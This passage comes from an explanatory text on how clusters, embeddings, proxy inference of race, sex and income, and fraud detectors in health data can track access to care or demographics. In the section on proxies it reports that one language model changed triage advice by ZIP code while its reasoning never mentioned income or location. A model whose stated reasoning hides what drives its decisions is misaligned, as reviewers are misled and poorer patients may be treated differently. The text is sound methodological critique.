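In real data, too, the main division can follow a social variable. Orlenko, Freda and colleagues, in *Cluster Analysis reveals Socioeconomic Disparities among Elective Spine Surgery Patients*, studied 5,214 spinal fusions (operations that permanently join vertebrae) performed at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles between 2013 and 2022. They described each operation with 45 columns, including laboratory results, past illnesses, drugs, insurance, marital status and what happened after surgery. They tried seven clustering methods with various settings, and k-means with two clusters scored best.

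They then tested how well each column, on its own, could predict a patient's cluster. Insurance type predicted it with 100% balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy averages the share of correct predictions in each cluster, so guessing would give 50%. Age came next, at 79.1%. One cluster contained every patient with commercial insurance, and the other contained every patient with public insurance. The few uninsured patients were spread over both.

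The algorithm split patients by insurance, which was one of its 45 inputs and not something it discovered from their health. The split probably followed insurance rather than another input partly for a mathematical reason. When nearly everyone has one of two values, k-means can put each value in its own cluster and remove almost all of that column's variation. If a blood test's results follow a bell curve, splitting them in the middle removes only 64% of the variation. Orlenko and colleagues then clustered each of the two groups again, and both new splits followed categories, which fits this explanation. The commercially insured split into married people and everyone else, and the publicly insured split by whether they went home after surgery or to a rehabilitation or nursing facility.

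The two insurance clusters barely differed overall. A common measure of separation is the silhouette score, which for each patient is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

where a is the average distance to the other members of the patient's own cluster and b is the average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. A score near 1 means that the patient is well inside a distinct cluster, and a score near 0 means that they are on the border. The average here was 0.098, so a typical patient was only about 10% closer to their own cluster than to the other one. This is compatible with the 100% for insurance, because one column can separate two groups perfectly while the others overlap almost completely.

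The silhouette score measures how separate the groups are on the chosen columns. It does not measure whether those columns were the right ones, so a higher score would not have meant that the clusters reflected medical differences better. In the four-patient example, the score is 0.46 for the division by access and −0.13 for the division by illness.

The insurance clusters are also partly age clusters. Orlenko and colleagues used the label "medicare" for all public insurance, and about 89% of those patients were 65 or older, the age at which most Americans become eligible for Medicare. Much of this group's poorer health is to be expected at their age, though the paper associates the group with lower socioeconomic status.

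When the researchers compared patients of similar age, some differences remained, such as lower haemoglobin and more anxiety among the publicly insured. Of the publicly insured patients under 65, 16% were Black, compared with 5.7% of the commercially insured. But only 266 publicly insured patients were under 65, and people under 65 usually qualify for Medicare because of a disability, so their higher pain scores may come from the condition that qualified them for insurance.

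### Whether the same groups come back

An analyst can test a clustering by repeating it. *Identification of sensorineural hearing loss subtypes using unsupervised machine learning* recommends doing so on slightly altered data and from different starting points, and ideally on data from elsewhere. To compare two groupings of the same patients, researchers often use the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which looks at pairs of patients:

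$$\text{ARI} = \frac{n_{AB} - E}{\tfrac{1}{2}(n_A + n_B) - E}, \qquad E = \frac{n_A\, n_B}{M}$$

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of pairs each grouping puts together, n_AB is the number both put together, M is the number of all possible pairs, and E is the overlap expected by chance. Identical groupings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. Four patients form six pairs. The division by access puts two pairs together and the division by illness puts two other pairs together, so the index is −0.5, lower than expected by chance.

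Salman, Javvadi and colleagues (2026) ran unusually thorough tests of this kind in *Unsupervised Phenotyping of Atrial Fibrillation Using Variational Autoencoders*. Their study, ATLAS-AF, covers 13,967 patients with atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, at one Boston hospital. A neural network compressed 35 columns of data into ten numbers per patient, and k-means sorted the patients into six phenotypes, or patient types based on their records. Four standard scores pointed to different numbers of clusters (four, six, seven and eight), so choosing six was a judgement call.

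The researchers kept the trained network and repeated only the k-means step on random subsamples. The groups were almost the same each time, with an adjusted Rand index (ARI) of 0.954. The ARI fell to 0.406 when they also retrained the network, so reporting only the first test would have made the results look far more reliable than they were.

Even 0.406 overstates the agreement. Salman and colleagues shuffled every column separately, which destroys all connections between a patient's age, illnesses and drugs, and reran the whole procedure. The ARI was still 0.199, presumably because the procedure tends to split a lopsided or yes-or-no column at the same place every time. The usual baseline of zero for "no structure" was therefore too low for this procedure, and two of the six phenotypes reappeared only slightly more reliably than groups in shuffled data.

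The groups did contain information about illness. The share of patients who died ranged from 11.1% in one phenotype to 48.1% in another. The gap between the highest and lowest groups was at least 18.8 percentage points in all 100 repetitions and never more than 4.4 points in the shuffled data. However, the patients in each group changed between repetitions, and the phenotype with the most deaths was the same as in the original analysis in only 36% of them. Researchers can use such groups to describe a population, but a hospital should not use them to decide how to treat an individual, as Salman and colleagues also say.

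Three of the 35 inputs measured hospital use: total days in hospital, number of hospital stays, and whether the patient had ever been in intensive care. The share of patients with an intensive care stay ranged from 33.6% to 77.8% across the phenotypes, a spread of 44.2 percentage points. When the researchers removed the three inputs and rebuilt the phenotypes, the spread fell to 25.1 points. Nearly half of the original spread therefore came from using these inputs to define the phenotypes.

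Removing the utilization columns seemed to have little effect on how patients were grouped. The new groups agreed with the original ones at an adjusted Rand index (ARI) of 0.438, compared with 0.400 when the model was refitted on unchanged inputs. Salman and colleagues conclude that the utilization columns did not determine the grouping. That is a fair reading, but the groups vary so much from run to run that this test could easily miss a moderate effect.

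Results from different datasets also often disagree. *Building ADMISSION*, a paper on a British research programme about patients with several long-term conditions, reports that clusters of heart and metabolic disease appear in most studies, but other clusters found in one dataset have not reappeared in others.

High stability doesn't solve the problem of access either. *Cluster analysis of high-cost patients in Japan* sorted patients into 18 groups by their monthly medical costs. The groups were very stable, with an ARI of 0.908 to 0.972 between runs, but they are still patterns of spending.

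### What embeddings pick up

Analysts can't remove the utilization columns from embeddings, because embedding columns have no names. Xian and colleagues used embeddings from a model that learned to predict next year's diagnoses and procedures from this year's. The model had no information on age, sex or identity, but when the researchers plotted the patients on a two-dimensional map, age was strongly associated with one axis and sex with the other. The next section explains how a model can recover traits that an analyst has withheld.

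Patients' positions on the map also varied with the hospital system, or site, where they had joined the research network. Xian and colleagues emphasise age and sex, which had the strongest effects of any single variable. But in their published figures, the 12 sites together account for more of the variation than age does on the first axis (a sum of squares of 6.8 million, compared with 3.5 million) and slightly more than sex does on the second. Maps of this kind distort distances, and in the embeddings themselves age and sex each accounted for the most variation on one of the two main dimensions, with site second on both. Sites may differ in the patients they recruit as well as in how they record care, so the effect of site is not necessarily all bias. Still, two people with the same illnesses could end up in different clusters because they went to different hospitals.

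The same study shows how differences in hospital use can reverse a medical finding. At first, women seemed to be diagnosed younger than men in almost every category of disease, which contradicted earlier research from Denmark. But the women also had more visits (an average of 99.7, compared with 86.1 for men) and had started going to hospital younger. After Xian and colleagues adjusted for both, 204 conditions still showed a significant difference in age at diagnosis, and women were diagnosed later in 140 of them.

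The adjusted result is more plausible, partly because it agrees with the Danish study, but it isn't certain. Becoming ill early leads to more visits, so adjusting for visits can also remove a real difference in when the illness began. Only records of when symptoms started could settle this, and they rarely exist.

Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) provide an even clearer case in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*. They trained a model, Delphi-2M, on the histories of 402,799 volunteers in UK Biobank, a large British health study, to predict the rates of more than 1,000 diseases. The histories came from several sources, including hospital records, family doctors' records and the volunteers' own reports, but not every source was available for every person. When a source is missing, all the diagnoses that normally come from it are missing too.

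The model learned these gaps. For diseases that appear only in hospital records, it predicted rates that were on average ten times higher in people who already had some other hospital record. For example, hospitals supplied 93% of the diagnoses of septicaemia, a dangerous infection of the blood, and the model predicted a rate eight times higher for people with any other hospital data.

Some of this is real, since people who have been in hospital tend to be sicker. Shmatko and colleagues accept that but conclude that some of the associations are artefacts of how UK Biobank assembled its data. They also found traces of the data sources in the model's internal map of diseases, where conditions that doctors usually diagnose in the same setting tend to lie close together. An analyst who looked for clusters on that map might mistake a group of "hospital diseases" for one with a shared biological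 cause.

This remains possible even though the model was only slightly less accurate on records from 1.9 million people in Denmark. The Danish diagnoses came from hospital and death registers, so the test could not show how the model performs for people who are missing hospital records but have other records.

### Naming the groups

K-means returns numbered groups, and people then name them, usually by finding the columns on which a group differs most from everyone else and choosing a medical phrase that fits. In ATLAS-AF, one group was named "High AF Chronicity", which sounds like long-lasting atrial fibrillation. The name was based mainly on the time between a patient's first and last hospital admission with a code for the condition. For the half of the patients who had only one such admission, that time was zero, however long they had had the disease. When Salman and colleagues removed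 this column and a related count, the group broke up and one defined by obesity and sleep apnoea appeared. They now describe the original group as a marker of repeated contact with the health system.

Another group, "Low Comorbidity Burden", had few recorded illnesses and the fewest recorded deaths. Follow-up lasted a median of only 5.3 days, because the hospital usually had no information about these patients after they went home. Depending on what happened to those who left, between 10.2% and 94.4% of the group could have died within a year, yet a doctor could easily take the few recorded illnesses and deaths to mean low risk. The short list of illnesses may also partly reflect informed presence, the tendency of frequent patients to collect more diagnoses.

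A cluster's name can also make what a clinic offers look like a trait of its patients. In *Hybrid care engagement phenotypes and glycemic outcomes in diabetes*, Clifford, Kemper-McIsaac and colleagues (2026) clustered 10,671 adults with type 2 diabetes in two San Francisco health systems by how often they used office visits, video visits, telephone visits, online messages and unscheduled calls. In the public system, which serves many low-income patients, the largest group was "Telephone Reliant", at 35% of patients. In the university system, the researchers found a "Digitally Leaning" group instead.

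The public system had built its remote care around the telephone. Its patients averaged 0.01 video visits per quarter, compared with 0.31 at the university, and the median number of video visits was zero in all four of its groups. Patients there could hardly have become "Digitally Leaning" in the same way. Clifford and colleagues say that the health system shapes how patients engage with care, but a label in a patient's file would not include that explanation. The researchers also chose the number of groups, preferring four clusters because they were easier to interpret, although two had a slightly better silhouette score (0.25 compared with 0.22).

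*Healthcare utilization patterns and medication burden in post-COVID syndrome* is clearer about what it measures, because names like "Low Utilizers" and "High-Intensity Users" describe how much care patients used. But it presents these groups as phenotypes of patients with a disease, and one of the four, the "Extreme Outlier", is a single person out of 76. A hospital that renamed the "Low Utilizers" as "mild cases" would be making a medical claim that visit counts can't support.

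### Using a cluster to correct a disparity

Some researchers, including Orlenko and colleagues, reply that a cluster based on unequal care is useful because it reveals the inequality. Orlenko's team planned to build a model to predict the results of spine surgery and first clustered the data to look for sources of bias. In the second round of clustering, Black patients made up about 10% of each of the two subgroups with poor outcomes, compared with 6.75% of the whole sample. Clifford and colleagues make a similar case, suggesting that health systems track their groups over time and offer help, in the patient's own language, with online accounts and video visits to those who use digital care least.

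Clustering can have this benefit, but it is often an indirect way to get it. Orlenko and colleagues already had columns for insurance and race, so a table of outcomes by insurance, race and age would show the gaps without clustering. Clifford and colleagues could see before clustering that 88% of the university's patients had an active online account, compared with 22% of the public system's patients. Clustering adds information when the disadvantage depends on a combination of factors that nobody thought to tabulate.

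The benefit also depends on how the clusters are used. Orlenko and colleagues propose adding the cluster labels to models that help surgeons and patients choose an operation. If such a model predicts a poor result for publicly insured patients, a hospital could arrange more support after surgery, or a surgeon could decide not to operate. One of the clusters can't be used to make that decision before surgery, because it depends on where patients went after they left hospital.

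A more direct approach is to build unequal access into the model. Chiang, Shanmugam and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Disease Progression Models That Capture Health Disparities*, did this for heart failure. They treat the severity of a patient's disease as a hidden number that starts at some level at the first visit and then changes at a steady rate:

$$Z_t = Z_0 + R\,t$$

Here Z₀ is the severity at the first visit, R is the rate of change and t is the time since that visit. Test results and the number of visits both depend on severity. The model lets groups of patients differ in how ill they are at the first visit, how fast they get worse, and how often they see a doctor at the same severity. Chiang and colleagues prove that if these differences exist, a model that ignores any one of them will underestimate how ill the disadvantaged group is. For example, a person from a group that visits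 less often at the same severity is probably sicker than you would guess from their number of visits.

The model, fitted to 2,942 heart failure patients at a New York hospital system, estimated that Black patients first came for care about 3.0 years later in the course of the disease than White patients, and Asian patients 3.8 years later. Black patients also had 10% fewer visits than White patients with equally severe disease. The full model placed more visits by Black and Hispanic patients in the most severe quarter than a version that ignored these differences. A hospital that used the full model's ranking to offer extra care would therefore reach more Black and Hispanic patients.

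This model describes disease progression and doesn't sort patients into types. The same idea can work in clustering, though, and Chiang and colleagues cite an earlier clustering method that allows for patients who come in late. Unlike ordinary k-means, both approaches require someone to state in advance how access to care affects the records.

The heart failure model assumes that equally severe disease produces the same average test results in every group, which can be wrong. Without this assumption, the data could not show whether one group is sicker or has different typical results. The model also needs each patient's race or ethnicity. Because the researchers kept only patients who probably got most of their heart care within one hospital system, the estimates do not cover people whose care was scattered or who never saw a heart specialist.

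## How race, sex or income can be inferred after the field is removed

Deleting the race or sex column before the analysis, which computer scientists call fairness through unawareness, often fails to keep race or sex out of the patterns found in health data. Much of the same information is spread across the other columns, which is how the eMERGE embeddings could separate patients by age and sex when the model had neither as an input.

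### How weak clues add up

Some columns reveal a trait almost by themselves. A code for childbirth or prostate cancer gives the patient's sex, and the payer roughly indicates age. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026), people aged 60 or over account for 81% of X-rays of Medicare patients, compared with 28% for Medicaid and 32% for private insurance.

Most columns are weaker clues. A clinic's address hints at its patients' income and race, because neighbourhoods differ in both. A prescription can stand in for a diagnosis that someone has deleted. Visits that always fall in the evening may point to a job without paid time off. An algorithm can combine such clues. If they are independent within each of two groups, A and B, the odds that a patient with the row x belongs to A are

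$$\frac{P(A \mid x)}{P(B \mid x)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \prod_{j} \frac{P(x_j \mid A)}{P(x_j \mid B)}$$

Suppose the groups are equal in size and every column is a yes-or-no code, with "yes" recorded for 60% of group A and 40% of group B. Each "yes" multiplies the odds of A by 1.5 and each "no" divides them by 1.5, so the best guess is A when a record has more yeses than noes. This guess is right 60% of the time with one column, 83% with 21 columns and 98% with 101. Deleting any one of the 101 columns barely changes the accuracy.

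Real clues overlap. A patient with a diabetes code usually has a diabetes drug as well, so accuracy rises more slowly than it would if the clues were independent. But health records have thousands of codes, so there are still many clues to combine.

### Race from disease histories

In *RIDDLE*, Kim, Gao and Rzhetsky (2018) trained a neural network to fill in race and ethnicity, which are missing from many research datasets, including insurance claims. They used the records of more than 1.5 million patients in Chicago and New York, with about 15,000 columns for age, sex and medical codes. The network correctly classified 66.8% of patients as White, Black, Hispanic or Other.

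That accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that always guessed "Other" would have been right for 53.2% of the patients. A better measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen member of a group higher for that group than a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The network's average AUC over the four groups was 0.833.

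Seven of the ten most predictive codes were for examinations, screening or counselling, such as mammograms and routine check-ups, and the other three were for illnesses or symptoms. The network therefore drew heavily on the kind of care people received. When Kim and colleagues deleted 30% of the entries at random, accuracy fell only to 64.3%, which is consistent with the information being spread over many codes. Some of the accuracy may also come from the two cities, if they differ in their populations and coding habits.

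### Race from vital signs

In *Bias in vital signs?*, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) found that vital signs also contain information about race, even though they look more objective than medical codes, which reflect many choices by patients and doctors. The study matched Black and White patients from US intensive care units in 2014 and 2015 on age, sex, admission diagnosis and severity of illness, which left 844 in each group. Its models received only heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation from the first 24 hours.

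The best model distinguished Black from White patients with an AUC of 0.74. After tuning, the same type of model reached 0.74 for Hispanic and Black patients (222 in each group) and 0.67 for Hispanic and White patients (392 in each group). These scores are too low to identify a patient's race or ethnicity reliably, but they are well above chance even though the groups' typical values barely differ. The median heart rate, for example, was 87 for Black patients and 84 for White patients.

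Part of the explanation is the equipment. A pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, and skin colour affects its readings. Velichkovska and colleagues compared it with measurements from a line in an artery, and did the same for blood pressure:

| Inputs for telling Black from White patients | AUC |
|---|---|
| Oxygen from a pulse oximeter, heart rate and breathing rate | 0.72 |
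| Oxygen from an arterial line, heart rate and breathing rate | 0.60 |
| Blood pressure from an arm cuff, heart rate and breathing rate | 0.64 |
| Blood pressure from an arterial line, heart rate and breathing rate | 0.63 |
| How often staff took measurements, without the values | 0.57 |
| Invasive measurements only | 0.64 |

Nobody knows where the remaining signal comes from. The researchers suggest that the severity score they matched on may not mean the same thing in every group, or that doctors' decisions about who gets an arterial line differ between groups. They did not match on hospital, so differences in equipment and routine between hospitals with more and fewer Black patients could also contribute. The result doesn't hold for patients with heart failure, for whom the tuned model's AUC was 0.50, no better than chance. Hospitals can't solve the problem by deleting the vital signs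 too, because intensive care depends on them.

### What models keep without needing it

Liao, Voldman and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and diSentangling patient static information from time-series Electronic hEalth Records (STEER)*, tested whether a model trained for a narrow medical task discards everything else. Using MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston intensive care records, they trained models to predict either death or organ failure from measurements over time, without age, sex or race. They then trained new classifiers on the numbers that these models compute on the way to a prediction.

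The new classifiers reached an AUC of up to 0.851 for sex, 0.869 for age (above or below 67) and 0.810 for race. Classifiers trained on the raw measurements did only slightly better, at 0.857, 0.876 and 0.833, so the models had discarded very little information about these attributes. The best results fell to 0.729, 0.786 and 0.767 on records from other US hospitals, without retraining.

Liao and colleagues also added the patient's age, sex, race and chronic illnesses to the organ failure model's inputs, and its predictions did not improve. They take this as further evidence that the measurements already contained this information. The result would be the same if those traits didn't help predict organ failure.

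Doctors' notes also contain clues to a patient's race. According to *Machine learning data sources in pediatric sleep research*, sleep-related keywords in the notes of 44,244 young patients predicted their race or ethnicity with an average AUC of 0.72. This may be because sleep differed between the groups or because doctors wrote about it differently.

### When a withheld trait becomes an axis

All these studies needed labelled patients to train a classifier for the trait. Bingham, Arussy and Aran (2026), in *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair*, looked for cases in which an unsupervised method, which uses no labels, orders people by a withheld trait. They used a self-organizing map, a grid of units that each hold a typical record. For each person, the algorithm finds the unit with the most similar record and adjusts that record, and those of neighbouring units, slightly towards the person's. Each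 person gets three numbers: two for their place on the grid and one for the distance between their record and their unit's.

The data were surveys and a census dataset, not health records. The researchers ran the method on 22 questions about ethics and morals from the World Values Survey in five countries, leaving out age. The third number the method produced had a rank correlation with age of 0.85 in Canada and between 0.52 and 0.73 in the other countries, where 1 or −1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means none. On US census records from 1994 and 1995, the correlation was 0.83 for age and 0.69 for income. The researchers had first removed every census column whose correlation with the withheld trait exceeded 0.3, so deleting the field and its obvious proxies did not prevent the trait from being inferred.

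Five standard ways of compressing data, including principal component analysis and autoencoders, did much worse. Their rank correlations were at most 0.44, even when Bingham and colleagues searched each embedding for the best direction. The result depends heavily on the method, so the 0.85 correlation doesn't predict what a hospital using standard tools would find. A weak correlation in one embedding also doesn't prove that the data contain no information about the trait.

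The 0.85 itself may be unreliable. The Canadian map had about 195,000 units for 4,018 people. With so many units per person, the distance to the nearest one could depend on incidental details of training, such as the order in which the algorithm processed people. Someone else should repeat the experiment, preferably on patient records.

### From a correlation to a gap between groups

Bingham and colleagues also prove a formula that applies to any embedding. Suppose a trait s equals 1 for a share p of patients and 0 for the rest. Let ζ be a patient's position along one direction in the embedding, σ the standard deviation of ζ, and μ₁ and μ₀ the average positions of the two groups. The covariance of position and trait is

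$$\text{Cov}(\zeta, s) = p\mu_1 - p\,\bigl(p\mu_1 + (1-p)\mu_0\bigr) = p(1-p)(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

The correlation r is this covariance divided by the two standard deviations, σ and √(p(1−p)). Solving for the difference gives

$$|\mu_1 - \mu_0| = \frac{|r|\,\sigma}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

If the correlation is 0.8 and the groups are equal in size, their averages differ by 1.6 standard deviations. With the same correlation, if one group is 10% of the population, the averages differ by about 2.7 standard deviations.

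When two groups' averages on a variable differ by one standard deviation, the variable's correlation with group membership is 0.5 if the groups are the same size, 0.3 if one is 10% of the population, and only 0.1 if it is 1%. An auditor who dismisses correlations of 0.1 as negligible could therefore overlook a small group whose average is far from everyone else's.

The formula requires an ordinary correlation instead of a rank correlation, and a trait with two values. The highest ordinary correlations in the survey data were 0.80 for SOMtime and 0.43 for the standard methods. Age has many values, so people must be divided into two groups, and dividing them at the median age lowers the correlation. If age and position both follow bell curves, 0.80 becomes 0.64, and the gap between the groups is about 1.3σ instead of 1.6σ. An algorithm that then cut the population in half along this direction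 would put about 80% of the older people on one side, even though it was never told to sort by age. With the standard methods' 0.43, the share would be 64%.

### Recovery, reliance and harm

These results show that someone could recover a trait from the data, but not that a discovered pattern relies on the trait or that using the pattern harms anyone.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Someone can recover the trait | A classifier predicts it better than chance for patients who were not in its training data |
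| The pattern relies on the trait | The pattern changes when an analyst alters or removes the information about the trait and keeps illness the same |
| Using the pattern harms a group | People in the group get worse decisions or results than others with the same needs |

It is easier to show that a removed field can be inferred than to rule it out. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, ran hospital notes through a language model and tried to predict each patient's recorded race from the resulting vectors. There were five groups of equal size, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. A classifier was right about 32% of the time using the average of all the word vectors, and about 23% using only the last word's vector. The researchers then trained the model to make race harder to predict from the last vector. Accuracy with that vector fell to 20.3%, but accuracy with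 the average stayed at about 32%.

A weak classifier can also miss information that a stronger one finds. In *Shortcut or Overlap?*, Sharma (2026) used a standard method to try to remove age and sex from the embeddings of eye photographs. Simple linear classifiers could no longer detect either trait, but for one model, a small neural network could still tell people over 60 from younger people almost as well as before (AUC 0.721, down from 0.722).

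To test whether a model relies on a proxy for income, an analyst has to change the proxy and see whether the output changes. *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) gave three language models the same symptoms with different ZIP codes. One of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash, sent patients from poorer areas to the emergency room more often. None of its 2,100 responses mentioned income, cost or location, so a reviewer who read only its reasoning would have found no sign of this difference.

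A different test is to train a model with and without the race column. Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, did this for emergency patients and compared the predicted chances of admission across racial groups. This measures what the column adds. If the two models agree, the model without the column may be getting the same information from proxies.

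Another problem with erasing a trait from an embedding to see whether predictions get worse is that the disease may resemble the trait. Ageing and glaucoma both change the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, so erasing age could also remove real signs of glaucoma. In a dataset whose healthy people were younger than its glaucoma patients, Sharma found that erasing age and sex lowered the AUC by up to 0.09. The loss disappeared when Sharma paired each diseased eye with a healthy eye from someone of nearly the same age, so the models had used age as a shortcut. Among healthy eyes, the ten with the highest glaucoma scores belonged to people who were on average 15 years older than those with the ten lowest scores.

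How easily a trait can be recovered did not predict how much a model relied on it. In the same dataset, the model with the least information about age lost the most accuracy when Sharma erased age and sex. By contrast, *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* concludes that encoding these traits leads to gaps between groups. Sharma's test is stronger evidence about reliance because it changes the embedding and controls for age, but it covers only images and could miss effects below about 0.005 in AUC.

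Removing only a few suspicious dimensions from an embedding is a weaker test of whether a model relies on race. In *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Cancer Site Classification Models*, Shivanna, Spannaus and colleagues (2026) computed 400-dimensional embeddings from 3.5 million pathology reports. Twelve dimensions were among the 50 most important both for predicting where a cancer started and for predicting race. Removing them lowered accuracy on cancer site by 0.07%, and the researchers conclude that demographic bias did not significantly influence the results. But those 12 dimensions accounted for only 6.5% of the total importance in the race model, so the test left in nearly everything that predicted race and could not rule out that the cancer site model relied on it.

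An analyst may also misidentify the trait a model is detecting. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020) reports that a model could predict a patient's type of insurance from an X-ray with an AUC of 0.70. The model focused on joints and the edges of bones, which suggests it was detecting age. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, most differences between insurance groups within hospitals were no longer significant when patients of similar age were compared.

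Analysts can run similar tests on clusters. They can erase the trait, cluster again and count how many patients change groups, then compare that with how many change when the clustering is rerun with nothing erased. They can also check whether equally ill patients of different races end up in different clusters.

Harm depends on how people use the pattern. The language model whose answers changed with ZIP code sent poorer patients to emergency care more often, which could save the life of someone without a regular doctor or leave them with a large bill for a minor illness. We can't tell from the triage answers alone which happens more often. Harm can also occur when nobody has tried to recover a trait. Obermeyer and colleagues demonstrated such harm by comparing how ill Black and White patients with the same score were, without having to show that the cost algorithm could identify Black patients.

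Different harms need separate checks. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) found that, for chest X-ray models, the strength of the demographic information in a patient's images barely predicted whether an attacker could tell that the patient was in the training data. Erasing that information narrowed the gaps in missed disease between age groups but left the privacy risk unchanged.

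A comparison like the one by Obermeyer and colleagues requires data on race, so a hospital that deletes race from all its records, and not just from the model's inputs, can no longer make one. Velichkovska and colleagues therefore suggest using race and ethnicity data to audit algorithms. Auditors without this data must estimate race, sometimes from the same proxies that made deleting it ineffective.

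## Why outlier and fraud detection can flag small groups more often

A trait can affect which records an outlier detector flags even after an analyst deletes it from the data. *Fair Outlier Detection* (2020) warns that what counts as mainstream behaviour in a dataset tends to follow the majority's habits, so minorities can stand out more often. In insurance, a flagged record can lead to an investigation.

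### How a detector scores a record

Many current detectors use an autoencoder, a neural network in two parts. The encoder compresses each record into a few numbers, and the decoder tries to rebuild the record from them. If G(x) is the rebuilt version of record x, the outlier score is the reconstruction error:

$$s(x) = \lVert x - G(x) \rVert^2$$

Training minimizes the total reconstruction error over all records. The network's middle layer is too small to keep every detail, so the network reduces the total error most by learning the most common combinations. It reconstructs rare combinations badly and gives them high scores. The analyst sorts the records by score and flags the top few per cent, often as many as the investigators have time to check.

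To see how group size affects the scores, suppose an insurer has data on 10,000 clinics. Group A has 9,500 ordinary clinics, and group B has 500 clinics that mostly treat an immigrant community and have longer visits because they need interpreters. The simplest detector reconstructs every clinic as the average clinic and scores each one by its squared distance from that average. If typical visit lengths in the two groups differ by d, the average is 0.05d from a typical clinic in group A and 0.95d from one in group B. The difference in visit length therefore adds 0.0025d² to the scores in group A and 0.9025d² to those in group B, which is 361 times as much. If the groups were equal in size, it would add 0.25d² to both.

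### Flagging 5% of all records

Suppose the insurer flags the 500 clinics with the highest scores, which include 4% of group A and 24% of group B. In each group, 2% of clinics commit fraud, and the detector catches every clinic that commits fraud.

| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinics | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Flagged | 380 (4%) | 120 (24%) | 500 (5%) |
| Fraudulent | 190 | 10 | 200 |
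| Flagged but honest | 190 | 110 | 300 |

Half of the flags in group A are correct, compared with one in 12 in group B. An honest clinic has a 2% chance of being flagged in group A and a 22% chance in group B. These differences are not visible in the overall flag rate of 5%.

If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, group B's average needs to be only about one standard deviation higher to produce such a gap. A stricter cutoff would then increase the ratio between the groups' flag rates. If the insurer flagged only the top 1%, it would flag about 0.7% of group A and 7.5% of group B, and the ratio would rise from 6 to more than 11.

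*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) reports the same effect in census data, for a screening rule that raises an alert when a person has enough attribute matches. Asian and Pacific Islander men had 2.5 times as many matches on average as Black women. Their false alert rate was 4.1 times as high with a threshold of three matches and 107 times as high with a threshold of seven. This rule counts matches rather than measuring rarity, but any score with a cutoff far in the tail can produce similarly large gaps between groups.

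### Group size is not the only cause

In *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*, Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024) tested four detectors on simulated data. They began with two groups of 1,000 people with equal shares of true outliers. Then they made one group smaller, made its measurements noisier, removed some of its true outliers or disguised some of its members as belonging to the other group. All four detectors had fairness problems, though they were vulnerable to different changes.

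Ding and colleagues conclude that biased data only partly explain the unfairness, which also arises when a group is naturally small or varied in a way that conflicts with the detector's assumptions. An isolation forest, for example, cuts the data at random places and counts how many cuts it takes to separate a record from the rest. Records in thinly populated regions take few cuts to separate, so they get high scores. The local outlier factor compares a record's distance to its nearest neighbours with those neighbours' distances to their own. A small group whose members resemble each other can therefore get ordinary scores if it has enough members to be each other's neighbours.

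Noise is a particular concern in health records because access to care affects how regular a record looks. Someone who sees a doctor every three months has similar totals each year, while someone who puts off care may have two years with no entries followed by an expensive emergency admission.

The choice of detector can also determine who gets investigated. In *Exploring a Hybrid Deep Learning Approach for Anomaly Detection* (2025), an isolation forest and an autoencoder each flagged 1,140 of 71,196 mental healthcare billing declarations, but only 184 were flagged by both. That overlap is ten times what would be expected by chance, yet most declarations flagged by one method were not flagged by the other.

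### Overbilling in Medicare claims

Shekhar, Leder-Luis and Akoglu (2025), in *Can Machine Learning Target Health Care Fraud?*, used unsupervised detection to rank US hospitals by how suspicious their Medicare billing looks. Their data cover 7.3 million claims for hospital stays in 2017, from 4.6 million patients at 2,207 hospitals, plus the patients' claims from the previous five years. Medicare pays a fixed price per stay, based on a billing category determined by the hospital's diagnosis and procedure codes. It pays more for a spinal fusion when the patient has major complications, so a hospital can earn more by exaggerating how ill its patients are.

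The system combines three kinds of detector. One describes each hospital by how often it uses each of more than 40,000 diagnosis and procedure codes. Fraud would probably involve only a few codes, so five algorithms look for hospitals that are unusual on small subsets of the codes.

Another compares each hospital with peers that provide similar services or treat patients with similar chronic conditions. It calculates excess spending per stay as

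$$E_j = \sum_{c} \text{Cost}(c)\,\bigl(v_{j,c} - q_{j,c}\bigr)$$

where v is the share of hospital j's stays in billing category c, q is the share among its peers, and Cost(c) is the category's average price. If a hospital puts 30% of its stays in a $20,000 category and the rest in a $10,000 category, while its peers put only 20% in the dearer one, its excess is $1,000 per stay.

The remaining detector is a regression that predicts each patient's cost from their location and medical history, and attributes unexplained spending to the hospitals they visited. Together, these methods produce eight rankings, which a voting procedure merges into one.

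To check the result, the researchers searched US Department of Justice press releases about Medicare. About one in 12 hospitals appeared in them, compared with 21 of the 50 that the system ranked as most suspicious. That is 4.9 times the rate expected by chance. Averaged over longer and shorter lists, the improvement over chance was about twofold. The codes that pushed hospitals up the ranking tended to be vague and well paid, and sepsis was the strongest predictor. This fits overbilling better than it fits specialised treatment of rare diseases.

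The press releases are only a rough standard. The Department of Justice can't pursue every case, so some of the other 29 hospitals may also have overbilled. But a hospital counted as named if the name of its chain appeared, and the case did not have to involve the billing that the system found unusual. An earlier version of the study, *Unsupervised Machine Learning for Explainable Health Care Fraud Detection* (2022), ranked the Cleveland Clinic first. Its settlements concerned billing for a spinal procedure and payments to referring doctors at a health system it had acquired. The clinic counts as a success in the validation, although the researchers say that their evidence does not match the reasons for those settlements and does not show fraud by the clinic.

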